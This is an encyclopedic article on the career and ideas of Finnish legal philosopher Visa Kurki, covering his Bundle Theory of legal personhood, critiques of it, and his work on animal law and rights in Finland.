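# Visa Kurki: His Career and Work in Legal Philosophy

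## Legal studies in Finland and the Cambridge doctorate

Visa A. J. Kurki is a Finnish legal philosopher and Associate Professor of Jurisprudence at the University of Helsinki. Most of his work is about what it means to be a person in law. Lawyers use the word "person" in a special sense that covers companies and newborn children but not dogs, and most jurists would say that it did not cover slaves either. The status matters in practice. As Kurki notes in his short book *Legal Personhood* (2023), the Universal Declaration of Human Rights mentions a right to "recognition everywhere as a person before the law", and American campaigners have gone to court to win the same recognition for animals.

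### Rights, duties and the Orthodox View

Kurki works with a vocabulary that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld set out in two articles of 1913 and 1917. Hohfeld thought that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things, which he distinguished by the legal relations between parties. Suppose that Anna owns a bicycle. Her neighbour has a duty not to take it, and Anna holds a claim-right against him; the duty and the claim-right are the same relation, described from each party's side. Anna may ride the bicycle or leave it in the shed, because she owes nobody a duty either way. This freedom is a liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege. She can also sell the bicycle. Her agreement with a buyer makes the buyer the owner, and the neighbour then owes his duty to the buyer. Hohfeld called the ability to change legal relations a power, and Kurki usually calls it a competence. The neighbour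 cannot sell the bicycle without Anna's consent, and her protection against such a change is an immunity.

If Anna gives the bicycle to her infant son, the neighbour must still leave it alone. But the boy cannot sell it, release the neighbour from this duty or go to court, and legal philosophers disagree about whether he holds a right at all. According to the will theory, which H. L. A. Hart and Hillel Steiner defended, holding a right means controlling someone else's duty, so the boy has no rights because he controls nothing. According to the interest theory, a right protects some aspect of its holder's interests, whether or not the holder can enforce or waive it, so the boy does have one. Kurki follows the interest theory. In a note to his chapter *Why Things Can Hold Rights* (2017), he writes that young children have an owner's claim-rights but lack those of an owner's powers that require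 a more developed will.

The Orthodox View is Kurki's name for the usual definition of a legal person as an entity that holds, or can hold, legal rights or duties. *Shaving Ockham*, the legal scholar Raffael Fasel's review of Kurki's 2019 book, lists five formulations of this definition that Kurki discusses. The loosest requires at least one right or one duty, and a stricter one requires at least one of each. The others define a legal person by the capacity to hold rights and duties, by the capacity to take part in legal relations, or as a bundle of rights and duties. All five tie personhood to rights and duties of any kind, however slight.

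Defining a legal person as anything that holds rights causes a problem when combined with the interest theory. Most legal systems forbid people to inflict unnecessary suffering on animals. Under the interest theory, if this duty protects a dog's interests, the dog holds a claim-right. By the definition, the dog is then a legal person, which hardly any lawyer believes. Kurki avoided this conclusion by rejecting the definition.

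### From the Animal Welfare Act to a doubt about personhood

Kurki first came to the problem through animal law. Global Animal Law's profile *Visa A.J. Kurki*, which dates from his doctoral years, lists his first law degree as an LL.B. from Åbo Akademi, Finland's Swedish-language university. He wrote his bachelor's thesis on the Finnish Animal Welfare Act. He received a Master of Laws from the University of Helsinki in 2012, with a thesis on the legal rights of animals.

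When he won a prize in 2024, Kurki described how he moved from the one thesis to the other, according to the Finnish Academy of Science and Letters' *Prize for the Humanities 2024 to Associate Professor Visa Kurki* (2024). The Animal Welfare Act had made him wonder whether an animal can be a legal person, which he explained as asking whether an animal "can have rights in the eyes of the law". This explanation equates being a legal person with having rights, as the Orthodox View does. The equation comes very naturally in Finnish, where the term for a legal person is *oikeussubjekti* (the Academy's *Humanistipalkinto*, 2024). *Oikeus* means both "law" and "right", so a Finnish jurist who asks whether an animal is an *oikeussubjekti* almost inevitably asks whether it is a subject of rights. Kurki put that question in the title of a 2013 article in the law journal *Lakimies*, "Voiko eläin olla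 oikeussubjekti?" ("Can an animal be a legal person?"), which is listed on the University of Turku's page *Visa Kurki*.

By then Kurki had begun to doubt that being a legal person was the same as holding legal rights. In an interview with the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law at Cambridge (*Dr Visa AJ Kurki*), he recalled that almost everything he read for his master's thesis rested on the axiom that animals currently hold no legal rights because they are not legal persons. "The more I thought about this ...", he said. He wondered what difference personhood was supposed to make.

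If being a legal person simply means having legal rights, then saying that animals have no rights because they are not legal persons amounts to saying that they have no rights because they have no rights. If personhood is something further, someone has to explain what it is and why nobody can have rights without it. Kurki found that the literature on animals explained neither, and he came to think that the whole notion needed a systematic investigation.

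It is debatable how widespread the axiom was. Kurki's chief example is Steven Wise, the American lawyer who founded the Nonhuman Rights Project and argued that animals, being legal things, could not hold rights. Fasel replies that Wise acknowledged in a 1998 article that criminal statutes protecting animals already gave them claim-rights in some jurisdictions. But a few pages later, Wise also suggested that Hohfeld's legal relations hold only between persons, which would exclude animals. So Kurki did not invent the axiom, though at least one of the people he attributed it to was inconsistent about it.

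He kept up his work on animal law at Cambridge, where as a doctoral student he was chief editor of the *Global Journal of Animal Law*. He also worked on *Haluatko juristiksi?* ("Do You Want to Be a Lawyer?"), a 2014 introduction to law for prospective law students.

### The doctorate

Kurki started his PhD in January 2014 with a grant from the Kone Foundation, a Finnish research funder. His topic was now wider than animals. He set out to explain what people mean when they call human beings and corporations legal persons, and what it would mean to give nonhumans the same standing. He told the Lauterpacht Centre that his aim was fairly clear from the start, but that the writing was slow because he thinks things through by writing. He submitted the dissertation after three years and spent the first half of 2017 as a lecturer at Tampere. The University of Helsinki's research portal dates the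 degree to 22 July 2017. The thesis, *A Theory of Legal Personality*, won two Cambridge awards, the Yorke Prize and the Salje Medal, and grew into the book that Oxford University Press published in 2019.

His supervisor was Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher and one of the main defenders of the interest theory. Kramer first set out his version in "Rights Without Trimmings", his part of *A Debate over Rights* (1998), which he wrote with the will theorists N. E. Simmonds and Hillel Steiner. Kurki took from Kramer both Hohfeld's scheme and an aversion, which Fasel remarks on in both men, to treating "as simple that which is really complex". Kurki chose those words as an epigraph for his own book.

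The other was the interest theory. Hohfeld's terms sort legal positions into kinds but do not settle who holds them. Under the interest theory, one can find out by identifying a duty and asking whose interests it protects. Because this procedure does not rely on personhood, Kurki could first work out who has claim-rights and then compare the result with the list of those whom lawyers call persons. This check is not available to an adherent of the Orthodox View who decides who has rights by looking up who is a person.

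Kramer is willing to ascribe interests even to blades of grass, though he treats the protection of sentient beings as the central case of rights. In the 2017 chapter, Kurki used a narrower idea of interests and admitted that he was presenting a crude simplification of his supervisor's theory that kept the features his argument needed. After his doctorate, Kurki and Mark McBride edited *Without Trimmings*, a volume on Kramer's philosophy. It includes *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, a paper by the philosopher Joseph Bowen on whether the dead have rights.

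During his doctoral years, Kurki also examined where the Orthodox View came from. Many jurists trace the division of the world into persons and things to Rome, and in particular to Gaius, who in about 160 AD arranged his textbook of Roman law under persons, things and actions. In *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations* (2017), an article for the *German Law Journal*, Kurki doubts that Gaius meant to divide up reality at all. Slaves appear in the textbook among both the persons and the things, and Gaius never denies that they are persons. His law of persons dealt with the different statuses that people could have, free or slave, Roman or foreign.

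Kurki argues that early modern scholars created the strict division when they tried to turn Roman materials into a system. The French jurist Hugues Doneau gave *persona* a technical sense in the sixteenth century. In Germany, Hermann Vultejus then defined it as a human being with civil standing, and seems to have been the first to conclude that slaves were not persons. Leibniz, who hoped to build law up from basic terms as Euclid had built geometry, made persons the subjects of rights and things their objects, with occasional exceptions, such as a horse to which someone bequeaths a bridle. John Austin later brought the German ideas into English legal thought. Defenders of the Orthodox View therefore cannot appeal to two thousand years of settled usage, though this does not refute the view, since a late definition can still be a good one.

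In the same article, Kurki argues that a legal thing is best understood as property. On this definition, "person" and "thing" are not opposites. A corporation is both, since it is a thing to the shareholders who own it and a person to its clients. Historically, an outlaw from whom the law had withdrawn all protection was neither a person nor a thing.

### The 2017 volume and Tomasz Pietrzykowski

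In March 2017, four months before Kurki received his degree, Springer published a collection he had edited with Tomasz Pietrzykowski, a professor of legal theory at the University of Silesia in Katowice, Poland. Pietrzykowski had published a similar collection, *New Approaches to the Personhood in Law*, with the Brazilian jurist Brunello Stancioli the year before. In their introduction, Pietrzykowski and Stancioli (2016) warned against assuming that the legal concept of a person had finished developing. They thought that research on animal minds and the laboratory mixing of human and animal cells were already challenging it.

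Kurki and Pietrzykowski's *Legal Personhood: Animals, Artificial Intelligence and the Unborn* (2017) continued this discussion, with more emphasis on what legal personhood is. According to the publisher's description, the theory of legal personhood had been a relatively peripheral topic in jurisprudence for at least fifty years, but there was reason to return to it because activists were demanding personhood for animals and engineers were building driverless cars, which might one day be held responsible for the damage they cause. The book's stated aim, quoted in Oliver Wookey's 2018 review, also titled *Legal Personhood*, was "to problematize the assumptions that underlie the Western legal doctrines of personhood".

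The book has ten chapters in three parts. The first part, on identifying the legal person, has chapters by Bartosz Brożek on the many senses of "person", Ngaire Naffine on how lawyers modelled the person on men, and Lindroos-Hovinheimo on privacy and individualism in EU law. The second part, on persons, animals and machines, has chapters by Pietrzykowski, Kurki and Rafał Michalczak. The last part has four chapters on bioethics, on topics ranging from the comparison of animals with severely disabled human beings to the place of sex in Polish law.

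The book's title lists artificial intelligence alongside animals and the unborn, but the book gives it much less room. Jan Zibner (2018), in a review also titled *Legal Personhood*, found this disappointing. He was a doctoral student in Brno working on whether an AI could count as the author of a work in copyright law, and he had hoped for help. Michalczak does discuss software agents, comparing their intelligence with that of a young child and sketching how they might become legal subjects in war and in trade. Zibner thought the arguments were well structured but found no account of what kinds of personhood an AI might have, within what limits, and why the law should need such a change. He called the second part as a whole "quite vague and half-empty", and pointed out that the third part takes its examples only from human beings and animals. His complaint is fair if the book is judged by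 its title. Wookey, who read it for its contribution to animal law, was far happier with it.

In adjacent chapters in the second part, the two editors both reject the idea that everything in law is either a person with rights or a thing without them, but they disagree about what should replace it.

Pietrzykowski proposes a third category, non-personal subjects of law, designed mainly for sentient animals. Unlike things, these creatures have subjective interests that matter ethically and legally, but they cannot have most of the rights that persons have. He would give them only the right to be taken into account, which means that anyone making a decision that may substantially affect them must consider their vital interests, though other considerations may outweigh those interests. One test of this weighing is the principle of proportionality, by which courts ask whether a harm is out of proportion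 to the aim it serves. For example, a ministry setting the longest permitted journey for cattle trucks would have to weigh the animals' thirst and exhaustion against the hauliers' costs, but could still decide for the hauliers. Pietrzykowski considers the proposal's modesty a strength, and Wookey quotes his hope of escaping "the trap of empty radicalism".

In *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, Kurki tests the definition of persons as right-holders against different theories of rights, without proposing a new category. Under the interest theory, the definition includes too many persons. Foetuses qualify because they have rights against certain forms of abortion, and animals and slaves qualify because the law has protected both. Under the will theory, it includes too few, because infants do not qualify. Adding duties to the definition does not solve the problem, since slaves had legal duties. Kurki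 observes in a note that John Rawls endorsed the claim that they had none, but cited on the same page a book by the sociologist Orlando Patterson that contains a wholesale rebuttal of it.

Kurki concludes that personhood is a matter of degree. Like ownership, it is made up of separate but connected elements, and an entity has more or less of it depending on which of these "incidents of legal personhood" it has. Married women who could not dispose of their own property were persons, but not to the full extent. Animals may acquire a few incidents while remaining property. Kurki mentions a 2014 ruling in which the Oregon Supreme Court treated neglected animals as individual victims, so that one defendant was convicted on twenty counts instead of one.

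The editors disagree partly because Pietrzykowski wants to reform the law, while Kurki, in this chapter, wants to describe it correctly. But Kurki's description affects the case for reform. If the interest theory is right, a dog in a country with an animal welfare act already has claim-rights, and the right to be taken into account would be an addition to them. And if personhood has degrees, it is less obvious that animals need a separate category between persons and things. Pietrzykowski could reply that a ban on cruelty prohibits certain treatment of an animal but does not oblige a ministry or a court to weigh the animal's interests whenever a decision affects them, and that recognising the rights animals already hold does not create that obligation.

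Both men have continued to work on animal law. Kurki contributed a chapter to the *Research Handbook on Animal Law and Animal Rights*, which Edward Elgar published in 2025. Pietrzykowski edited the book with Birgitta Wahlberg, according to the University of Silesia's *Global handbook on animal law* (2025). Wahlberg teaches public law at Åbo Akademi, where Kurki took his first degree. Pietrzykowski's chapter, written with Małgorzata Lubelska-Sazanów, is about "dereification", the gradual move away from treating animals as objects.

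## The theory of legal personhood in his main books

In 2017 Kurki outlined the idea that legal personhood comes in degrees, and he developed it at length in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), which Oxford University Press has made free to read online. In the book, he asks what a legal person is and which entities could be one. He largely sets aside the question of who should be one, which is the focus of most debates about animals, foetuses and machines.

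### The argument against the Orthodox View

Kurki starts from beliefs about legal persons that most Western jurists share, and he judges definitions by how well they fit these beliefs. According to Fasel's list of them, born human beings who are alive and sentient are legal persons, and so are companies. Animals and foetuses are not legal persons, and slaves were not. Fasel also lists relevant differences between the legal personhood of an adult of sound mind and that of an infant or a severely mentally disabled person.

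Kurki then checks these beliefs against the main theories of rights. As he had argued in 2017, the Orthodox View counts too many entities as persons under the interest theory and too few under the will theory. Slaves in the United States before the Civil War could appeal against criminal convictions, and Kurki notes in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that the will theory would classify this as a right. Even under the will theory, then, the Orthodox View would count these slaves as persons, contrary to the shared beliefs. The Orthodox View, the modern theories of rights and the shared beliefs therefore cannot all be correct, and Kurki gives up the Orthodox View.

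A defender might try a stricter version of this view, which requires a legal person to have both rights and duties. A New York appeals court applied this test in 2014 when it refused to recognise a chimpanzee as a legal person because chimpanzees cannot bear duties. The court claimed that the law had consistently defined personhood this way, but the test also excludes infants, who cannot bear duties either.

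Lawyers in continental Europe usually define a legal person by the capacity to hold rights. Kurki thinks this makes sense in private law, where people acquire rights and duties by making deals and injuring one another, and one can sensibly ask who is able to acquire them. It makes less sense elsewhere. For example, a legislature that wants to protect someone from murder only has to make killing her a crime. Also declaring that she can hold rights under criminal law would add nothing. Kurki also imagines a woman, Solveig, who can own property and make contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill with impunity. She has the capacity to hold rights, yet it would be strange to call her a legal person.

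The Orthodox View also makes personhood all or nothing, which fits history poorly. American slaves were property for most purposes, but courts treated them as persons when they were accused of a crime. Women in many countries gained legal powers through a series of reforms, none of which alone turned them from nonpersons into persons.

### The Bundle Theory

The comparison with ownership, which Kurki had already drawn in 2017, helps to explain how the incidents of legal personhood can be held separately. A landlady still owns the flat she has let, though she may not enter it at will. Legal persons likewise have many of the incidents but need not have all, and Kurki sets no minimum number.

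He divides the incidents into passive ones, which even a newborn can have, and active ones, which require some ability to act and to understand legal matters. The table applies his list to a dog in a country with an animal welfare act, an infant, an adult of sound mind and a limited company. Details vary by country.

| Incident | Dog | Infant | Adult | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive: strong protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity | No, only against some maltreatment | Yes | Yes | Hardly applicable, as it has no body |
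| Passive: benefiting from special rights, for example as party to a contract | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passive: owning property | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passive: not being anyone's property | No | Yes | Yes | No, it belongs to its shareholders |
| Passive: standing to sue | Usually not | Yes, through a representative | Yes | Yes |
| Passive: victim status in criminal law | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Yes, for example after a theft |
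| Passive: suffering harm for which the law gives compensation | No, the owner receives any damages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Active: competence to manage all this without a guardian | No | No | Yes | Yes, through its officers |
| Active: legal responsibility | No | No | Yes | Yes, though not for crimes in every country |

The dog's claim-right against needless suffering is much weaker than the protection an infant has, and the dog has almost none of the other incidents on the list. The infant has all the passive incidents and none of the active ones, so she is a purely passive legal person. The company lacks two incidents that every human being has, but it is still clearly a legal person because it can own a factory, sue a supplier and pay damages.

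Other cases are less clear. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked a New York court to free a chimpanzee called Tommy by habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention. Kurki argued in the 2019 book that even if Tommy had won, he would have become a person only for the purpose of habeas corpus, because his status would still have been very different from that of a human being or a company. Kurki admits that the Orthodox View draws a clearer boundary and is easier to explain. The vagueness of his own theory is a real drawback, though anyone who drew a sharp boundary would have to identify the day on which married women became legal persons.

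Companies raise a further puzzle, because one human being can own several of them. If Mary sets up Mary Inc., the company's creditors normally cannot take her house, because the company's rights, duties and property are kept separate from her own. Kurki calls each of these two sets a legal platform. A platform has a name, and its parts affect one another, so if a loan bankrupts Mary Inc., its other creditors suffer too. It is also more or less separate from other platforms. Mary keeps her personal platform from birth to death, but she can sell Mary Inc.

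Lawyers use "legal person" both for the platform and for whoever holds the rights in it. Kurki now calls the term "systematically ambiguous", a phrase he adopted from Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi's 2020 review of the book. The distinction between the two uses helps him interpret the jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that a legal person simply is a set of rights and duties. In Kurki's terms, Kelsen was describing platforms.

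### Why a legislature cannot make a person of anything it likes

Many lawyers believe that a legislature can turn anything into a legal person. Kurki calls this the Anything-Goes View and tests it on a sip of coffee he took at 5.35 pm on 26 June 2022. He thinks it would be hard to understand what a law making that sip a legal person would mean. If so, there are some limits on what a legislature can make a legal person.

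One argument for the Anything-Goes View is that the law is whatever the competent authorities lay down, so trees have rights if a statute says so. In *Can Nature Hold Rights?* (2022), Kurki replies that a judge, who has to find out what a statute requires, may need to reason as if everything in it were true, but a theorist explaining the resulting rules does not need to. He imagines a corrupt elite that makes the Great Spaghetti Monster a legal person, grants it tax breaks and appoints itself as the monster's representative. A judge might have to speak of the monster's property, but a theorist should conclude that there is no monster and that the elite is channelling money to itself.

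Kurki had developed part of this reply in his chapter of *Without Trimmings*, the volume on Matthew Kramer. The chapter is about whether the interest theory is compatible with legal positivism, which treats the connection between law and morality as contingent. Kurki distinguishes between letting lawmakers decide who can hold rights and letting them decide what "right" means. Positivists need not accept either. Kramer, a positivist, holds that slaves and cattle are potential holders of legal rights in every legal system and that stones are potential holders in none.

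Kurki derives his own limit from the interest theory. A passive legal person must be able to hold claim-rights, and benefiting from a duty is not enough for that. If Maria repays Ali, his grocer may benefit too, but the grocer has no right to the repayment. Kramer devised a test to exclude such people and named it after Jeremy Bentham. In *Rights, Harming and Wronging* (2018), Kurki rebuilt the interest theory around this test. On his account, someone holds a right only if a breach of the duty would bring about something typically bad for them. Ali's going unpaid is the breach itself, whereas the grocer's loss is a further consequence. Kurki and Mark McBride, his co-editor on *Without Trimmings*, have disagreed in print about the interest theory.

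The further condition, ultimate value, comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A computer has instrumental value because it is useful. A man's friendship with his dog can have intrinsic value, which does not depend on usefulness, but Raz thought that this value still derived from the well-being of the man, who alone had ultimate value. Kurki thinks that the dog has ultimate value as well, because it is sentient. He connects ultimate value to the possibility of being wronged. A guardian who squanders an infant's money wrongs the infant, but nobody can wrong a plant by neglecting it. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, he accepts that rain is good for a plant, much as petrol is good for a car, but neither the plant nor the car has a point of view from which things could go well or badly for it.

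Kurki applies the condition to the Whanganui River in New Zealand. A 2017 act gave the river legal personhood under the name Te Awa Tupua and described it as a living whole with physical and metaphysical elements, in line with Māori beliefs. Kurki argues that the river cannot be an active legal person. If it floods a farm, it makes no sense to ask whether it foresaw the damage, and if Te Awa Tupua hires someone to remove plastic from the water, people will have to pay. The river cannot be a passive legal person either, because it is not sentient and nobody can wrong it. He concludes that Te Awa Tupua is a legal platform that people run to protect the river, much like a trust or a foundation. The Australian state of Victoria uses a body that manages its environmental water to achieve something similar without calling any river a person.

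The act is still valid law, and Kurki does not object to it. He compares it to an eighteenth-century English case in which the court treated Minorca as part of London so that a wrongfully imprisoned man could get justice. Such a fiction may be useful, and in New Zealand it also expresses respect for Māori beliefs. But Kurki assumes in his analysis that those beliefs are false. He acknowledges in the 2023 book that if the river were a spiritual being, it would probably have interests and perhaps agency, and could be a legal person.

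Defenders of the Anything-Goes View often cite companies, which are not sentient either. They argue that if the law can make a person of something invisible, it can also make one of a river. Kurki answers that this argument confuses the two meanings of "legal person". If a company is a platform, it consists of rights and duties, and asking what else could be a platform is like asking who or what can be a debt. If a company is an organisation, it is a group of people who can make decisions and have interests as a group. Such a group resembles a human being in ways that a river does not, and Kurki allows it to hold rights because it is made up of sentient beings. A company with a single owner and no organisation is only an additional platform for that owner.

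This makes companies an exception to the sentience requirement, though there is a reason for it. Permanently comatose people are a harder case. Kurki concedes that one could conclude that they cannot hold rights or be legal persons, which most lawyers would reject. His list of shared beliefs does not rule this out, since the only human beings it mentions are sentient. He also accepts that who has ultimate value is partly an ethical question, so someone who believes that plants matter for their own sake will draw the line elsewhere. This disagreement does not undermine his argument against the Anything-Goes View, which requires only that a statute cannot settle the question by itself, but it makes his claim that rivers cannot be legal persons less secure.

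### The symposium in Revus

In 2021 the journal *Revus* published a symposium on the 2019 book, with six contributions and Kurki's rejoinder. Fasel criticises his argument in the most detail, defending Steven Wise and arguing that Kurki misread Gary Francione, an American legal scholar who holds that animals lack proper rights because they are property. Wise wanted "dignity rights" for animals, and Francione wanted "respect-based rights", which prevent others from sacrificing the holder's interests for their own benefit. Francione wrote in 1995 that applying Hohfeld's scheme would give animals "all sorts of rights", but he did not think these should be called rights. He also acknowledged that bans on certain practices already gave animals a few respect-based rights. Kurki noticed this, but called it a concession that might be partly tactical.

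Fasel is right about Francione, who did not believe that only legal persons can have rights. The evidence on Wise is mixed. But Kurki's case against the Orthodox View does not depend on either writer, because the New York court and the continental definition of personhood are sufficient examples of that view.

Fasel's other proposal is a more serious challenge to Kurki's theory. He suggests that being a legal person means holding fundamental rights, and that this explains all the shared beliefs about who is a legal person without a long list of incidents. Human beings have fundamental rights, animals and foetuses generally do not, and slaves did not. Companies in many countries have some, such as the right to property.

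Fasel's proposal is simpler than Kurki's theory, but less so than it seems, because the fundamental rights it relies on are already small bundles. He defines them as complex sets of protections that competing interests cannot easily override and that the holder or a representative can enforce in court. He also leaves duties aside, so his account does not explain why an adult is liable for damage and an infant is not. If a country stripped companies of their constitutional rights but let them go on owning property, making contracts and suing, lawyers would still call them legal persons. Fasel's view works best for animals, because campaigners mainly demand fundamental rights for them. In the 2023 book, Kurki mentions the view when discussing the weaknesses of his own theory, and does not argue against it there. He adds in a note that his basic idea is also simple, since what matters is the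 number and kind of rights and duties an entity has.

Fasel also asks why there should be only one bundle. In 2020 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court considered whether a citizens' initiative for primates' fundamental rights conflicted with the Civil Code's definition of a person. It found that the definition did not apply in every area of law. Fasel infers that there may be several kinds of legal personhood with no feature in common. Kurki keeps a single concept because, he argues in the 2019 book, the incidents are functionally interconnected. For example, property is of little use to an owner who cannot take a thief to court.

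Kurki uses "legal subject" for statuses narrower than legal personhood, and he expands on the term in 2023. Anything that holds rights or duties is a legal subject, and an entity can be a subject of one field of law but not of another. He finds that Finnish criminal law protects the interests of human beings, companies, foetuses and animals, so all four are subjects of it in at least this sense, but animals are not subjects of contract law. Fasel objects that lawyers in civil-law countries use "legal subject" and "legal person" as synonyms, and Kurki agrees that their vocabulary favours the Orthodox View. The remaining dispute is largely about words. If a chimpanzee wins a habeas corpus case, Fasel would call it a person in one sense and Kurki would call it a subject of habeas corpus, but both can describe its rights in the same way.

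Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, asks why lawyers need the concept of legal personhood and prefers to examine the specific rights and duties that the law assigns to an entity. He also defends legal convention against Kurki's limits, arguing that if the law can appoint a priest to speak for a god, it can appoint someone to speak for a river or a rock. Kurki replies in 2023 that priests who believe in the rock's will may sensibly treat it as a legal person, and that a lawyer describing their duties may have to imagine that will. But an outside observer who believes that rocks have no will can still deny that the rock is a legal person. This does not refute Siltala, who does not think that personhood requires a real will.

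Siltala's question about the use of the concept is harder to dismiss. If we already know that a dog cannot own property or sue, we learn little from being told that it is not a legal person. Kurki's theory supports this point, because it breaks personhood down into the specific positions that Siltala wants lawyers to examine. But the concept is useful as a summary. A legislature that creates a new type of company can call it a legal person instead of listing every incident of personhood. Siltala's objection succeeds against people who use personhood as a reason for denying rights, and Kurki had criticised them too.

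Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu (2021), in *Animals, slaves, and beyond*, question the beliefs that Kurki's argument starts from. They see no reason why a definition must fit a grossly immoral belief, such as that slaves were not persons, merely because it was once widespread. Kurki could drop slaves from his list, since animals and foetuses would be enough to create the conflict. They also object that the conflict depends on contestable values and readings of the law. This is true, because someone who denies that animal welfare acts give animals rights can keep the Orthodox View. They add that neither criticism reduces the value of Kurki's analysis of the incidents.

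The legal philosopher Paweł Banaś addresses Kurki's limits on what can be a legal person in *Why cannot anything be a legal person?* (2021). He treats the problem as one about essences, or what makes something the kind of thing it is, and reinterprets Kurki's theory in that light. Brunello Stancioli compares the theory with the law of Bolivia and Ecuador in *A bundle of rights and Pachamama* (2021). Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, or Pacha Mama, but nature cannot own property or make contracts there. Kurki therefore thinks the constitution is better understood as declaring nature a subject of rights than as making it a legal person.

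### What the 2023 book adds

*Legal Personhood* is a short introduction to the whole field and covers the Bundle Theory as one position among several. Kurki begins by distinguishing the legal status of personhood from two other things that scholars study under the same name. One is the conception of human beings underlying an area of law, such as the rational agent in criminal law. The other is how law shapes the way people see themselves, a topic that goes back to the philosopher Michel Foucault.

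He also refines a distinction drawn by Ngaire Naffine, a contributor to the *Revus* symposium. Naffine contrasts realists, who want legal persons to match persons outside the law, with legalists, who see legal persons as purely legal creations. Kurki thinks this combines two separate questions. One is whether legal personhood depends on some broader idea of a person. The other is whether it is a status the law gives to an existing being, as when a master frees a slave, or a construct, as when a company sets up a subsidiary for tax purposes.

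The book then discusses particular groups, including children, companies, animals, nature and AI systems. Kurki's distinction between passive and active personhood is especially helpful for disability law. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires that disabled people be recognised as persons before the law and have equal "legal capacity". In Kurki's terms, recognition as a person is passive personhood, while legal capacity is the competence to decide about one's own affairs. A disabled adult whose guardian makes every decision may have full passive personhood and still lack what the convention means by legal capacity.

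## Posts, projects and animal law at the University of Helsinki

Kurki's lectureship at Tampere ended in July 2017, and all his posts since have been in Helsinki. He first joined the Helsinki Collegium for Advanced Studies, the university's research institute for the humanities and social sciences, and then became a postdoctoral fellow of the Academy of Finland, the national research funder, at the Faculty of Law. In October 2020 the University of Turku made him a docent in jurisprudence, a title Finnish universities give to established scholars qualified to teach in their field, whether or not they employ them. *Animal Law and Animal Rights*, a volume he coordinated with Mauro Zamboni of Stockholm University, appeared in March 2021, while he was still an Academy fellow. By June 2022 he was Associate Professor of Jurisprudence, a post he still holds.

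### The welfarist regime and the Helsinki Animal Law Centre

As a postdoctoral fellow, Kurki returned to the subject of his student theses. The university's rector gave him a grant for 2020–2022 to lead "Animals under a Welfarist Regime", a project on the theory and general principles of animal law. Kurki and Tero Kivinen, a doctoral researcher, came up with the idea. In the University of Helsinki's *Pandemics and health crises illustrate the importance of research in animal law*, Kivinen explains that people had been writing about animal law for quite some time but had taken many of its key concepts for granted.

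The group calls the dominant model of Western animal law the "welfarist regime". Under it, people may own animals, rear them for food and experiment on them, but may not make them suffer unnecessarily. The first such laws, passed in the nineteenth century, dealt with blatant abuse. Later laws aim to give animals sufficient welfare, but authorities often enforce them poorly.

Much therefore depends on what counts as necessary. Finland's Animal Welfare Act of 1996 required people to treat animals well and forbade causing them unnecessary pain. Yet it allowed farmers to castrate piglets and reindeer calves without pain relief, as Kurki pointed out in the University of Helsinki's *Fundamental animal rights must be written down in the Constitution*. Animals on fur farms lived in cramped cages, while the same species had much better conditions in zoos, where people could see them. Finnish lawmakers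 seem to have treated suffering as necessary if an industry needed it, without considering whether the industry itself was necessary.

Abolitionists, led by Gary Francione, think the whole regime is a mistake. They argue that animals are abused because people own them, and that welfare laws mislead the public by making this ownership look acceptable. Kurki's group invited Francione to give a keynote at its conference in Helsinki in June 2022. Kurki does not accept that one has to choose between animal welfare and animal rights. He thinks the supposed opposition comes partly from ambiguities in the word "right".

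Kurki now directs the Helsinki Animal Law Centre, where the other four researchers from the project also work. Its *People* page lists nine researchers in all. Veera Koponen is trying to identify the general principles of Finnish animal law, and Kivinen has studied how wind power affects the rights of animals. Xin Zheng, who joined in 2025, is exploring whether Chinese law could give pets a status between property and citizenship.

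Kurki surveys the field in *A Bird's-Eye View of Animals in the Law* (*Modern Law Review*, 2024), which the blog post *Feathers and Theory* (2024) called "superb". He argues that describing animals as things and property is simplistic and sometimes incorrect. Focusing on Europe, he distinguishes a Commodity Regime, which was the rule for millennia, from a More-than-Commodity Regime. An owner can normally use up or destroy a commodity as he likes. A law against cruelty treats a cow as more than a commodity because it restricts, for her own sake, what the farmer may do to her.

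### Animal rights in the Finnish constitution

Kurki has publicly argued that animals already hold some legal rights, though weak ones. He did so in a September 2025 conference keynote, "Why Animals Already Hold Rights", and the abstract of Kurki (2025), in *Legal personhood and animals*, presents the same possibility. He thinks one can read the Finnish animal welfare act as giving animals a right to good treatment and a right not to suffer unnecessarily, whereas lawyers usually say that such acts impose duties on people without giving animals any rights.

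He gives a historical explanation for the usual view. The German scholars who shaped the modern concept of a legal person in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were mostly interested in private law, and animals do not make contracts.

In the university's article about the constitution, however, Kurki said that it was "high time to consider animals too as legal persons", and the article's writer added that only legal persons can have rights. The writer's statement is the Orthodox View, which Kurki rejects, and is probably a simplification. Kurki's own remark is easier to reconcile with his theory, because if personhood comes in degrees, a law that gave animals stronger protection and standing to sue would make them persons to a greater extent than they are now.

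Kurki also wants the Finnish constitution to include fundamental rights for animals. The Finnish Animal Rights Law Society, of which he was vice-chair when he spoke to the university, has submitted a proposal to add them. The constitution does not currently protect animals, so parliament can freely write exceptions into the Animal Welfare Act. Ordinary legislation may not contradict the constitution, and anyone who violated animals' constitutional rights would be breaching the constitution as well as the act. Kurki does not expect harsher punishments to achieve much.

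The effect would depend on the wording. If the constitution banned unnecessary suffering, someone would have to decide which suffering was necessary, and if they decided as Finnish lawmakers have, the piglets would be no better off. A right without that qualification would change more, but farmers would have more reason to oppose it.

### The American lawsuits

In the United States, campaigners have mainly gone to court. The Nonhuman Rights Project asks judges to declare particular animals legal persons so that they can be freed by habeas corpus. Kurki criticised this approach in "Legal Personhood and Animal Rights" (*Journal of Animal Ethics*, 2021). According to the blog post *Kurki (2021) on Legal Personhood for Animals* (2023), he objects that it makes the judge's decision more momentous. If animals are things without rights and the judge has to turn one into a person with rights, a ruling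 in its favour seems to overturn millennia of precedent, and the judge may even wonder whether people could still keep cats and dogs.

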